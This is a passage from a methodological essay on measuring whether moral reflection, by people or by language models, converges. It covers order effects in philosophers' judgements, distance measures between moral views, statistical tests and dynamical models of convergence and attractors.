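Tennant and colleagues set the models to minimise randomness, used one seed for each, and report no exact reruns. Commercial models aren't fully repeatable even at that setting, so some of the 13–22% may be noise. But noise can't explain all of it, because random flips would favour the earlier consideration about as often as the later one.

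### Philosophers and the trolley problem

The human evidence comes from comparing groups who saw the same cases in different orders. In the Switch case, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one. In the Push case, the only way to save the five is to push a man into the boxcar's path. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012, *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*) gave cases like these to professional philosophers and two comparison groups, and found order effects of similar size in all three.

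Their 2015 study recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, almost all of them PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Diverting the boxcar (Switch) averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it followed a case of pushing a man (Push) or dropping him through a trapdoor, a difference of 0.62 standard deviations. Ratings of Push differed by only 0.18 standard deviations between orders. Among people who read Switch first, 24% rated Switch and Push the same, compared with 45% of those who read Push first. Because the order was assigned at random, this gap implies that at least 21% of participants, subject to sampling error, would have answered differently in the other order.

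Expertise did not help, even among philosophers who specialised in ethics or reported stable opinions on it. Reflection did not help either, but it was brief. Schwitzgebel and Cushman made half the participants wait 15 seconds before answering and encouraged them to consider counterarguments and other ways of describing the case. These participants took a median of 98 seconds on the first boxcar case, about twice as long as the rest.

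Wording had a larger effect. Participants chose between a programme that would certainly save some of the people at risk and a gamble that might save all or none of them. Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the options were described in terms of deaths, but only 32% did when the same options were described in terms of lives saved. The figures for non-philosophers were 83% and 43%.

A lasting change in someone's principles would matter more for moral reflection than a change in one rating, because she would apply those principles to later cases. The evidence for such changes conflicts. In the 2012 study, philosophers also said whether they accepted the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel 2012) reports that 62% accepted it after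 reading Switch first and 46% after reading Push first. When the researchers ordered two pairs of cases to favour the doctrine, 70% accepted it, compared with 28% when the order discouraged it. But in 2015 the figures were 59% with Switch first and 62% with Switch second, and the confidence interval ruled out an effect as large as the original 16 points. Several differences between the questionnaires may explain the discrepancy, but the effect on principles is not established.

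The effect on judgements of cases looks more secure. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reproduced it, and *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), a guest post on the philosophy website Daily Nous, says later findings have confirmed it. The point-of-view edits also have a human counterpart. Schwitzgebel and Cushman report that Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich found philosophers about as sensitive as other people to whether a scenario cast them as the person acting or as an observer, although the two groups shifted in different directions.

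### Whether order and point of view carry information

One might object that these changes are relevant. People usually have reasons for the order in which they raise points, and anyone describing their own quarrel has an interest in the verdict. A sensible friend might well become suspicious when a narrator starts defending himself. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva accept that their point-of-view rewrites can subtly change how responsible a character seems, how prominent his intentions are and how close the reader feels to him.

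A version of the objection applies to the rescue programmes. David Mandel has argued that people may read "200 people will be saved" as meaning at least 200, and "400 people will die" as at least 400, in which case their choices could be rational. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the same wording should then have the same effect wherever it appears, but people's second answers moved towards what they would have chosen under the wording they saw first. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also expected a smaller effect among experts, who presumably knew that the numbers were exact, but the experts did not show one.

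When the philosophers were asked about double effect, they had all read the same cases, so the two groups had the same information apart from the order itself. One reader of Schwitzgebel's post pointed out that fitting a principle to one's judgements about cases is a respectable way to do ethics, and reflective equilibrium requires it. This might seem to defend the philosophers' changing principles too, but it defends only the step from judgements to principle, not the effect of order on the judgements.

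A researcher can test the objection about order by announcing at the start that a coin toss decided which argument comes first. The woman can learn something about a speaker's priorities from the order only if the speaker chose it, so any difference that persists can't be due to a reasonable inference about those priorities. For point of view, the researcher could state in both versions that an uninvolved witness has confirmed the facts, which would remove one good reason to treat the narrator differently. Another reader suggested telling philosophers about order effects and letting them reconsider. Schwitzgebel thought this might shrink the effect, but might also enlarge it by making people more eager to be consistent.

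### Screening changes before a run

The following rule uses the deliberator's own standards where possible and keeps first answers out of the selection.

1. Write down exactly what changes and how many words it affects.
2. Show both versions to several people who haven't seen any results. Ask whether the facts and reasons are the same, and whether the difference should affect the answer. Put the second question to the deliberator as well, in advance, or to a language model in a separate conversation.
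3. If everyone agrees that the difference shouldn't matter, count the change as slight. If they disagree, run it but report it separately.
4. Keep the change whether or not it alters the first answer.
5. Add two controls: an irrelevant sentence that shouldn't change the answer, and a new fact that should.

Checking only a sample of the rewrites may not be enough. Two reviewers read 100 of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's altered posts and judged that every one preserved the central conflict. Even with no failures in 100, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3%, which is not negligible compared with a flip rate of 7.5%.

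The researcher needs the control that should change the answer because a model that tells everyone to give away a tenth of their income would pass every test of stability. For the woman, this control could be the news that she has lost her job. If runs with that news still end at the same percentage, their agreement after a change of order shows only that the model is rigid. The control also helps the researcher judge how large the other effects are. In the conversations that Tennant and colleagues simulated, a relevant new constraint moved the advice by up to 0.66 points on average, about five times the largest average shift towards a user's opinion.

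The control needs screening too. In one of those conversations, Claude Opus 4.6 advised a guest to expose a resort that was exploiting local people. The guest then said that guards would search everyone's devices and that she was leaving in two hours. The model told her to stay safe, memorise the details and report the resort once she was home. Tennant and colleagues cite this as resistance to a new consideration, but the guards only gave her a reason to delay reporting. Proof that the accusations were false would have been a better control.

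## Measuring the distance between endpoints

When the woman's endpoint was the percentage of income she gives away, a researcher could compare two runs by subtracting one percentage from the other. A fuller record of her moral views would include her verdicts on particular cases, how sure she is of them, which values she puts first, and the principles she states. Two endpoints can be close in one of these respects and far apart in another, so whether the runs seem to agree can depend on which measure the researcher uses.

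### Three endpoints and ten cases

Suppose three runs of her deliberation end with these principles:

- A: "I must prevent serious harm to anyone when the cost to me is small."
- B: "My duties come from my relationships, and trade now relates me to everyone."
- C: "I must prevent serious harm to anyone when the cost to my family is small."

The researcher then asks for a verdict on each of ten cases. The woman estimates the stakes of each case, meaning how much a wrong answer would matter, by dividing 100 points among the ten. To keep the arithmetic simple, the stakes are the same at all three endpoints.

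| Must she... | Stakes | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ruin her clothes to save a drowning child? | 10 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| give a tenth of her salary to a malaria charity? | 6 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| give half of her salary to it? | 6 | No | No | No |
| help a neighbour before a stranger in equal need? | 1 | No | Yes | No |
| donate after an earthquake abroad? | 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| give blood? | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
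| give a kidney to a stranger? | 5 | No | No | No |
| report a colleague who steals from a charity? | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| tell a friend that his favourite charity achieves nothing? | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| spend an inheritance on vaccines that would save hundreds of lives, instead of on a bigger family house? | 60 | Yes | Yes | No |

### Verdicts and probabilities

Hamming distance is the share of cases on which two endpoints give different verdicts. If v_i(k) is endpoint i's verdict on case k, and there are K cases,

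d(i,j) = (1/K) × (number of cases where v_i(k) ≠ v_j(k)).

This gives 0.1 for A and B, 0.1 for A and C, and 0.2 for B and C, so the disagreement over the neighbour counts as much as the one over hundreds of lives.

The measured distance also depends on which cases are used. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), a study of whether language models can predict their own behaviour, kept only dilemmas on which three other models gave clearly different answers. Endpoints would probably look further apart on such dilemmas than on everyday cases, so the researcher should choose the cases before seeing any results.

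A yes or no also doesn't show how firm the verdict is. When a language model did the reflecting, the researcher can ask many copies of the endpoint the same question and record how often they answer yes. Suppose each endpoint gives the verdict in the table 90% of the time, except in the neighbour case, where A and C answer yes 45% of the time and B answers yes 55% of the time.

Jensen–Shannon divergence compares two such sets of probabilities, p and q, with their average, m:

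JSD(p,q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m), where KL(p‖m) = Σ p(o) log₂[p(o)/m(o)]

and the sum covers the options o. It is 0 when the probabilities are identical and 1 when the endpoints never choose the same option. Averaged over the ten cases, it is 0.001 for A and B, 0.053 for A and C, and 0.054 for B and C. The disagreement over the neighbour almost disappears, because it was close to a coin toss at every endpoint.

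A simpler measure is Euclidean distance on the probability simplex, which is the set of all possible probabilities over the options (a line segment for two options, a triangle for three):

d(p,q) = √Σ[p(o) − q(o)]².

The average distances are 0.01, 0.11 and 0.13. With two options, this distance is √2 times the measure in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025), which is the difference between the share of people who call an action acceptable and the share of a model's answers that do.

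The two measures differ most when probabilities are near 0% or 100%. Moving from 50% to 60% and moving from 0% to 10% both give a Euclidean distance of 0.14, but the Jensen–Shannon divergences are 0.007 and 0.052. Jensen–Shannon divergence therefore suits a researcher who cares about the difference between never recommending torture and occasionally recommending it. She will need many answers to detect that difference, since ten answers in a row that reject torture are compatible with a true recommendation rate of about a quarter.

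### The MoralChoice survey

Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, used a version of Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how much wording affects a model's moral choices. Their survey, MoralChoice, gave 28 language models 687 scenarios with a clearly better action, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, and 680 without one. They asked about each scenario in six forms, made from three templates and two orders of the actions, and sampled five or ten answers to each. If p_z is the model's probabilities under form z, and p̄ is their average over the six forms, then

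consistency = 1 − (1/6) Σ KL(p_z‖p̄).

A model scores 1 if it has the same probabilities under every form, and 0 if it always chooses one action under three forms and the other action under the rest.

Scherrer and colleagues also measured how uncertain a model was within each question form, to distinguish uncertainty about the scenario from sensitivity to the wording. Three small OpenAI models, all long since superseded, were confident within each form but inconsistent between forms, even when one action was clearly better.

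Their threshold for calling a model consistent, 0.6, was lenient. A model that picks whichever action comes first 85% of the time would reverse its preference whenever the order was reversed, yet it would score 0.61 for consistency. Its uncertainty would also be 0.61, below their limit of 0.7, so it would count as both consistent and certain. Random sampling, however, lowers consistency scores. With ten answers per form, a model whose probabilities never changed would score about 0.94 on average rather than 1, unless those probabilities were close to 0 or 1.

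The same formula works for reflection if the researcher replaces the six question forms with different starts and the immediate answers with answers from the endpoints.

### Values and principles

To compare rankings of values, the researcher can count the pairs of values that two endpoints put in opposite orders. With n values, C pairs in the same order and D pairs in opposite orders, Kendall's tau is

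τ = (C − D) / [n(n − 1)/2],

and (1 − τ)/2 turns it into a distance from 0 to 1. Suppose A ranks preventing suffering first, followed by fairness, loyalty, promises and freedom. B has loyalty, promises, suffering, fairness, freedom. C has suffering, loyalty, fairness, promises, freedom. A and B disagree on four of the ten pairs, A and C on one, and B and C on three, so the distances are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3. A and B, which were closest in their probabilities, are now furthest apart.

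The ranking depends on how the researcher obtains it. She can ask the model which of two values matters more, or infer the answer from its choices in dilemmas, as *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) does by counting how often a model favours each value when two conflict. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) compared both methods for 16 values in 24 models. For one large Llama model, the correlation between the two rankings was about 0.2 when the model had to pick a value every time, and about 0.7 when it could answer "equal" or "depends" to the direct questions. When models could also answer that way in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because they so rarely chose a side. If longer deliberation makes a model say "it depends" more often, its rankings will rest on fewer choices and vary more by chance, and a researcher studying reflection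 could mistake that variation for a change in values.

For stated principles, the researcher can sort each endpoint's reasons into fixed categories and use the Jaccard distance between the sets P and Q that two endpoints cite:

d(P,Q) = 1 − (number of principles in both) / (number in either).

If A cites harm, beneficence and justice, B cites harm, promise-keeping and gratitude, and C cites harm, beneficence, justice and gratitude, the distances are 0.8 for A and B, 0.25 for A and C, and 0.6 for B and C.

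*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) found that humans and language models can reach the same verdict for different reasons. Human annotators and seven language models judged 500 moral scenarios, and the three strongest models matched the human majority on 88–89% of verdicts. In one scenario, someone refuses to pay cash at a toll booth because the car is stolen. All the annotators and models rejected the excuse, but two of the three annotators called it irrelevant to the toll, while every model called it morally wrong.

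For everyday wrongdoing, the principles people cited and those models cited had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.35, compared with 0.42 between one person and another. Most of the apparent gap was therefore ordinary variation among people. Machidon and colleagues also caution that a model's stated principles may not be what caused its verdict.

Some researchers use questionnaire scores instead. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) compares a model's scores on five kinds of moral concern, x, with the average scores of 1,282 Norwegians, μ, using the squared Mahalanobis distance

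d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

where Σ is the matrix of variances and covariances among the respondents. A difference counts for less if people vary a lot in that direction. In a perturbation experiment, Σ could come from the exact reruns, so that a shift would count for more where exact reruns hardly vary. With five scores, this needs at least six exact reruns, and in practice many more.

### The text itself

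Researchers often compare texts through embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes so that similar passages get similar lists. The cosine distance between embeddings u and v is

d(u,v) = 1 − (u·v)/(|u||v|).

The crudest embedding counts how often each word appears. With word counts, the distance between the woman's statements is 0.09 for A and C, 0.81 for A and B, and 0.75 for B and C. A and C differ only in "me" and "my family", and that difference is why they disagree about the inheritance.

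Trained embeddings can fail in the same way. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a safety check that used cosine similarity to detect changes in an instruction's meaning. It missed all 56 harmful changes, including one from "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug", which scored 0.96. The choice of embedding model matters, though. When Frias matched the amount of shared wording, the two best models scored a paraphrase above a reversal about 79–90% of the time. This test used only ten pairs of each kind.

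Cosine similarity also needs a baseline. Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, had eight models list the morally relevant features of 1,000 cases, with and without irrelevant distractions. The lists for the two versions had an average similarity of 0.80–0.86. Lists for unrelated cases scored 0.57–0.69, so the baseline is well above zero. The result suggests that the distractions left most of the content intact. But because Kilov and colleagues pooled three responses to each version before comparing versions, it doesn't show whether the distractions changed the content more than asking again would have.

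### Loss by the other endpoint's standards

The last measure is how much would be lost, by one endpoint's standards, if someone acted on the other's advice. Let u_i(a) be the value that endpoint i gives to action a, and a_j(k) the action that endpoint j recommends in case k. Then

L(i,j) = Σ [u_i(a_i(k)) − u_i(a_j(k))] / Σ [u_i(best in case k) − u_i(worst in case k)],

where both sums cover all the cases. In the example, this is the total stakes of the cases on which two endpoints disagree, divided by 100. It is 0.01 for A and B, 0.60 for A and C, and 0.61 for B and C.

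Research on reward functions, which are numerical descriptions of what an artificial agent should pursue, has produced a more rigorous version of this idea. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that two reward functions can be numerically close and still rank the agent's possible behaviours in opposite orders. *STARC* (2023) gives a family of distances that avoid this problem. A small STARC distance guarantees that an agent optimising one function loses little as measured by the other, and a large distance guarantees that it could lose a lot.

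The loss from following A's advice, judged by C's standards, can differ from the loss from following C's advice, judged by A's, so it makes sense to report both. If C regarded the inheritance as a close call worth 10 points instead of 60, following A's advice would lose 10 of C's 50 points, or 0.20, while following C's advice would still lose 0.60 by A's standards. A more serious difficulty is that some moral views don't assign numbers to outcomes. Someone who thinks that no number of saved lives justifies a murder can't say how many points the murder is worth.

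Here are all the results together. Scales differ between rows, so only the order within a row is comparable.

| Measure | A and B | A and C | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts (Hamming) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Probabilities (Jensen–Shannon) | 0.001 | 0.053 | 0.054 |
| Probabilities (Euclidean) | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Value rankings (Kendall) | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Stated principles (Jaccard) | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
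| Text (cosine) | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.75 |
| Loss by the other's standards | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Measures can disagree in this way on real data too. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) had language models rate 78 moral dilemmas from 1 to 7, and reworded a fifth of the dilemmas twice as a check. A model's most likely rating stayed the same across all three wordings in only 50–75% of these dilemmas, but the order in which it ranked them hardly changed (a correlation of at least 0.87). The shifts in rating are a problem for someone who needs a ruling on one case, but less of a concern for someone who wants to know a model's general outlook, because the ranking is fairly stable.

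Loss is the most relevant measure if the question is whether it matters which run somebody acts on. Principles matter more for predicting verdicts on new cases, although it is safer to ask about those cases directly. The researcher should name her preferred measure in advance, because with seven to choose from she could probably find one that shows convergence.

### The start and the run

Once she has a measure, she can use several runs from each start to work out how much of the spread comes from the start and how much from chance events during the run. Suppose three runs from the woman's original start end with her giving 20, 22 and 27% of her income, three from a second start end with 9, 13 and 14%, and three from a third end with 30, 32 and 40%.

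The variances within the three starts are 13, 7 and 28, which average 16. This is the part due to the run. The three means are 23, 12 and 34, and their variance is 121. Some of that is luck, since means of three runs would differ a little even if the start had no effect. The correction is

variance due to start = variance of the means − (variance due to run)/(runs per start) = 121 − 16/3 ≈ 116.

The start therefore accounts for 116/(116 + 16), or about 88% of the variance.

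Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, used a similar method to separate the effect of wording from variation between repeated answers. One open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, rated dilemmas differently under equivalent wordings, with a spread of 0.345 on a scale from −1 to 1. Its typical variation within a wording was zero, so only repeating the same question would have made it look perfectly stable.

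A permutation test shows whether an apparent effect of the start could be luck. The researcher calculates the average distance between runs from different starts and subtracts the average distance between runs from the same start. Then she shuffles the start labels and recalculates. The test works with any of the distances above. The nine runs in the example can form three groups of three in 280 ways, and no other grouping separates them as well as the real one, so p = 1/280, or about 0.004. When there are too many arrangements to list, a random sample is enough. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which tests whether models follow a group's answers, uses a sample of 20,000.

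With only two starts and three runs from each, there are ten ways to divide the runs into two groups of three, so the p-value can't fall below 0.1 however large the effect. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) had the same limit when it looked for two families among six kinds of moral concern. It found no evidence of them, but its test couldn't have reached the usual threshold of 0.05.

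The shuffling must also follow the experiment's design, so if each perturbed run has a matching exact rerun, the researcher may swap labels only within pairs. In one of Frias's comparisons, the p-value was about 0.00001 when the matching was ignored and about 0.002 when it was used. Extra questions put to the same endpoint don't count as extra runs. Huang collected 1.35 million answers, but they concerned at most 18 dilemmas in any comparison, so he calculated his uncertainty from the dilemmas rather than the individual answers.

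### Testing for clusters

The start can affect the endpoints without producing clusters, since different starts might move the endpoints smoothly along a scale. Clusters can also exist when the start has no effect. If every start leads to a demanding view half the time and an undemanding one the other half, the endpoints form two clusters, but the variance due to the start is zero.

False clusters are easy to find in a small number of runs. If endpoints are equally likely to fall anywhere on a scale, five runs have a 31% chance of producing two neighbouring endpoints at least 40% of the scale apart, which would look like a gap between two clusters. With 20 runs, the chance is below 0.1%.

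Clustering software doesn't protect against this, because it will divide any data into groups. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) used hierarchical clustering to group models by their moral stances. This method joins the closest items first and continues until everything belongs to one tree, so it would produce a tree even from random numbers. Scherrer and colleagues used the same method but had stronger evidence for one of their groups. Across the ambiguous scenarios, the choices of GPT-4, two Claude models and PaLM 2 all correlated at 0.75 or higher with one another, and at 0.28 or lower with those of every model in the most distant group.

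A high share of explained variance isn't enough to establish distinct groups either. Cutting a single bell curve at its mean "explains" 64% of its variance, and the best cut through a small sample usually explains more. A fairer test is to generate a thousand sets of artificial runs from one bell-shaped cloud with the same variances and correlations as the real endpoints, find the best split of each set, and count how many are as clean as the real one. For yes-or-no verdicts, the artificial runs could instead vary along a single scale from undemanding to demanding, which would make the verdicts correlate without creating any groups.

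The researcher should then compare the groups with the noise floor. If the distance between two groups is no larger than the usual distance between exact reruns that end in the same group, the division means little. If the groups are well separated, she can check where the exact reruns from each start ended up. When they all fall into one group, the start probably decides the outcome, and when they fall into both, accidents during the run do. (Ko and Geiping's basin separation score, which they developed for long conversations between language models, also concerns how distinct such groups are.)

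Finally, she can check whether the clusters recur under a second measure. A groups with B, apart from C, when she compares probabilities, but with C when she compares text. Such a conflict doesn't prove that the first clusters were false, but it limits what she can claim. For example, runs might cluster by text because Singer was the last reading in some of them and his vocabulary carried over, even though the verdicts formed no groups. The second measure should use new material where possible, such as verdicts on ten new cases, because two calculations from the same paragraph can be affected by the same quirk of wording.

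## How the spread of endpoints should change as reflection lengthens

If two runs end ten percentage points apart, reflection may have brought them together from fifty points or driven them apart from one, so a single measurement of distance isn't enough to tell its effect. A researcher who records the woman's view after every argument she reads can plot how the distance between runs changes. The curve should have a different shape under agreement, several attractors, drift and chaos.

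### A model with one number

Suppose x(t) is the share of her income that the woman thinks she should give away after t arguments. Measure it from 20%, in units of ten percentage points, so that 0 means 20% and 1 means 30%. A very simple rule for how it changes is

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + noise.

Each step multiplies her distance from 20% by a. The noise stands for stray thoughts and other accidents that differ from run to run. It averages zero and has a standard deviation of 0.1, or one percentage point.

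Now compare runs that start at 0 with runs that start at 1. The noise cancels out on average, so the average gap between the two sets after t steps is a^t. Runs within a set differ only through noise. By step t, the rule has multiplied an accident from k steps earlier by a^k, so the variance among exact reruns is

0.01 × (1 + a² + a⁴ + … + a^(2(t−1))).

The table gives its square root, the standard deviation. (The average distance between two exact reruns is 1.13 times as large.)

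| | Gap due to the start: 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | Spread due to noise: 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| a = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| a = 1.2 | 2.5 | 6.2 | 38 | 0.34 | 0.92 | 5.8 |

With a = 0.8, reflection shrinks the differences between runs. A ten-point gap is no larger than the noise after roughly eight arguments, and falls to about one point after ten. The runs never agree exactly, because new random differences arise as fast as reflection removes the old ones.

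With a = 1, which is undirected drift, the original disagreement persists and each argument adds random noise. The noise grows with the square root of the number of arguments, so it would take 100 arguments for the noise to match the original gap.

With a = 1.2, reflection magnifies both the starting gap and the noise, and the gap stays about 6.6 times as large. If the runs had started only 0.1 apart, the noise would have exceeded the gap within two steps, and a researcher with few runs could easily have missed the effect of the starting point.

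The growth rate of the gap is ln a, which is −0.22, 0 and 0.18 per step in the three cases. Exact reruns, by contrast, begin with no spread, so their spread grows at first even when a = 0.8. With a = 1, the logarithm of their spread rises by an average of 0.13 per step between steps 1 and 10, although nothing is magnifying their differences. A positive growth rate over a few early steps is therefore weak evidence of instability, and this applies to the growth rates observed in committees of language models. Researchers should check whether the rate holds steady, as under magnification, or keeps falling, as under drift (to about 0.05 by step 10).

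The case a = 1.2 is unstable but not chaotic. Runs of a chaotic system stay within bounds, whereas here the two sets of runs would differ by 107% of the woman's income after 13 steps. Capping her answer at 0% and 100% wouldn't produce chaos either, because the runs would collect at the caps. In a chaotic system, something has to fold the runs back over one another, as Lorenz's doubling rule does when it sends numbers above one half back down. Under that rule, the average gap between two runs levels off at about one third.

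### Two attractors

A small change to the unstable rule gives it two attractors:

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) − 0.2x(t)³.

Near zero the cubed term is negligible, so differences grow by 20% a step as before. Further out, the term slows the runs' movement away from zero until they settle at +1 or −1, where the woman gives 30% or 10% of her income. Without noise, a run that starts at +0.01 ends at +1, and one that starts at −0.01 ends at −1. The gap between them is 0.02 at the start, 0.12 after ten steps, 0.73 after 20 and 1.91 after 30, then levels off at 2.

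This curve, like the one for chaos, rises exponentially and then flattens. But here small differences grow only while a run is on its way to an attractor. Once the run is close to +1, each step shrinks them by about 40%. In a chaotic system, small differences keep growing on average for as long as the run continues. After the curve flattens, the views stop changing if there are two attractors, whereas under chaos they keep moving and only their average distance is steady.

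A grid of starts separates the two cases more clearly than a single pair can. With 100 starts evenly spaced from −0.99 to +0.99, neighbours are 0.02 apart. When there are two attractors, only one of the 99 neighbouring pairs, the one on either side of zero, ends at different attractors. With twice as many starts, there is still only one such pair, now out of 199. Under the doubling rule, nearly every neighbouring pair would separate, and using twice as many starts would only delay this by one step.

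An intricate boundary, like the damped pendulum's, can look like chaos on a coarse grid. If ε is the distance between neighbouring starting points, the share of neighbouring pairs that reach different endpoints is roughly proportional to ε^α, where α is 1 for a smooth boundary. If α were 0.2, the researcher would have to make ε 32 times smaller to halve that share.

With noise, a run that starts near the boundary can end on either side. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, a run from +0.01 would end at +1 only about 53% of the time, and a run from +0.3 about 97% of the time. The researcher therefore needs several exact reruns at each grid point, and should look for a steady rise across the grid in the share of runs that reach a given endpoint. For the woman, the grid could be her initial confidence that distance makes no moral difference, from 5% to 95%.

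### False signals

Stopping too early can hide either convergence or divergence. If two runs of the two-attractor rule start at +0.10 and +0.12, their gap grows to 0.08 by step ten, almost four times its original size, but falls below 0.01 by step 20 because both are approaching +1. A researcher who stopped at step ten would report divergence. She might also report that the runs from +0.01 and −0.01 agree, because they are only 0.12 apart at step ten, even though they are moving toward opposite attractors.

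A scale with a top and a bottom can make runs seem to converge. Suppose that in one run the woman's confidence that she must save the drowning child rises from 90% to 99%, and in another it rises from 99% to 99.9%. The gap has fallen from 9 points to 0.9, but the odds still differ by a factor of about ten. A similar limit probably affected *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026), which presented language models with patients whose habits, such as heavy drinking, may have contributed to their kidney disease. The study compared seven model families with and without extended reasoning. Reasoning raised the models' ratings of the patients' responsibility in five families, mainly for the illness and for being denied a transplant. Ratings of responsibility for the habit itself already averaged 4.4 out of 5, and Hosseini and colleagues think these ratings moved less because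 they were near the top of the scale. A researcher who had asked only about the habit could have concluded that the models' views were settled.

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text, so in long runs some systems drop or summarise the oldest part. If the changed argument has disappeared by step 50 and every run has since read the same material, the runs may agree because nothing different is left in them. People forget too, but forgetting an argument isn't the same as finding it outweighed. To find out which happened, the researcher can ask at the end for a summary of the early arguments, or put the changed argument back and see whether the runs separate again.

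The opposite problem arises when the change never goes away. A reworded case normally stays in the model's text for the whole run, so it pushes the view at every step as well as changing where it starts. If a = 0.8, reflection removes a fifth of the gap at each step, but if the wording also adds 0.05 each time, the gap settles at 0.25 instead of vanishing.

Repetition can look like settled judgement. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* shows a 2025 example in which a model got stuck in a loop, repeatedly affirming its earlier steps. Each affirmation made the opening word of the next one more probable. If a run about charity did this, the woman's recorded view would stop changing without any further reflection. A control that ought to change the answer, such as the news that she has lost her job, should distinguish such a loop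 from settled judgement.

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, found that models' performance converged when they were repeatedly instructed to correct themselves. They attribute this to the repeated instructions activating moral concepts, which reduce the model's uncertainty. This is convergence within a single run. A model could become certain in each run and still settle on different answers across runs, as the two-attractor rule shows.

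Spread can also persist for harmless reasons. If the woman doesn't mind which of two equally good charities gets her money, her choice will vary between runs however long she thinks. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) tried to exclude indifference and ambiguity by writing 175 short, clear questions that had high stakes or an obviously good answer. They asked each question 20 times, and another model sorted the answers into incompatible positions. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged the equivalent of only 1.06 equally common positions per question. So the noise floor can be very low on clear questions, but it is probably higher on questions that people would want to reflect on for a long time, which are usually less clear.

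### Instant and thinking modes

Many language models can either answer at once or write out some reasoning first, so researchers can compare two lengths of reflection. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) makes this comparison for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. Each model judged 100 moral scenarios three times in each mode, giving a yes-or-no verdict and naming the ethical framework it was using, such as utilitarianism or deontology (an ethics of duties). Madur then compared the majority answers from the two modes.

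| Model | Average reasoning tokens | Verdict changed | Framework changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model processes, so Claude's "thinking" was a sentence or two long. Gemini's instant mode also did a little reasoning, because Madur couldn't switch it off completely.

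The changed verdicts show that a model's typical answer shifted, but not whether its reruns moved closer together or further apart. Madur reports the variation between reruns only in passing. Depending on the model and mode, the three verdicts disagreed on 0 to 7 of the 100 scenarios, and the three framework labels on 4 to 22. A 1% change in verdicts could easily be noise, while 8% or 9% probably includes some real effect. Madur concludes that reasoning changes the stated rationale more often than the verdict, but the labels also varied more between reruns in the same mode, so some of that difference may be noise.

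Madur's main measure, agreement between the five models, hardly changed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance, was 0.78 in instant mode and 0.79 in thinking mode. On the 21 scenarios where the models had disagreed in instant mode, the average number of pairs of models that agreed rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10. On four of the 79 scenarios where all five had agreed, they no longer did. Some movement in both directions would be expected even if thinking had no effect, because Madur sorted the scenarios by their instant-mode answers, and unusually high or low agreement tends to be less extreme when measured again.

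The scenarios included ten pairs of paraphrases and ten sets of three versions that differed only in details such as nationality or age. Across the five models, thinking raised the number of paraphrase pairs with conflicting verdicts from 2 to 4 out of 50, but lowered the number of inconsistent sets from 9 to 5 out of 50. These numbers are too small to show whether longer reasoning makes verdicts more or less sensitive to small changes.

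### Changes of framework within one chain

In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B each work through about 1,200 scenarios in four steps: identify the moral issue, consider intentions and context, evaluate from several perspectives, and reach a judgement. For each step, another language model divided 100 points among five ethical frameworks. The framework with the most points changed between one step and the next 55.4–57.7% of the time. It stayed the same through all four steps in only 16.4–17.8% of reasoning chains.

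The reasoning was probably less erratic than these figures suggest. The leading framework often had only about 35 of the 100 points, so a small redistribution could change which one led. If the leader had been picked at random from the five frameworks at each step, it would have changed 80% of the time, and fewer than 1% of chains would have kept the same leader throughout. The prompt also gave each step a different task. All three models leaned most towards utilitarianism at the third step, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the request to consider several perspectives may have encouraged this.

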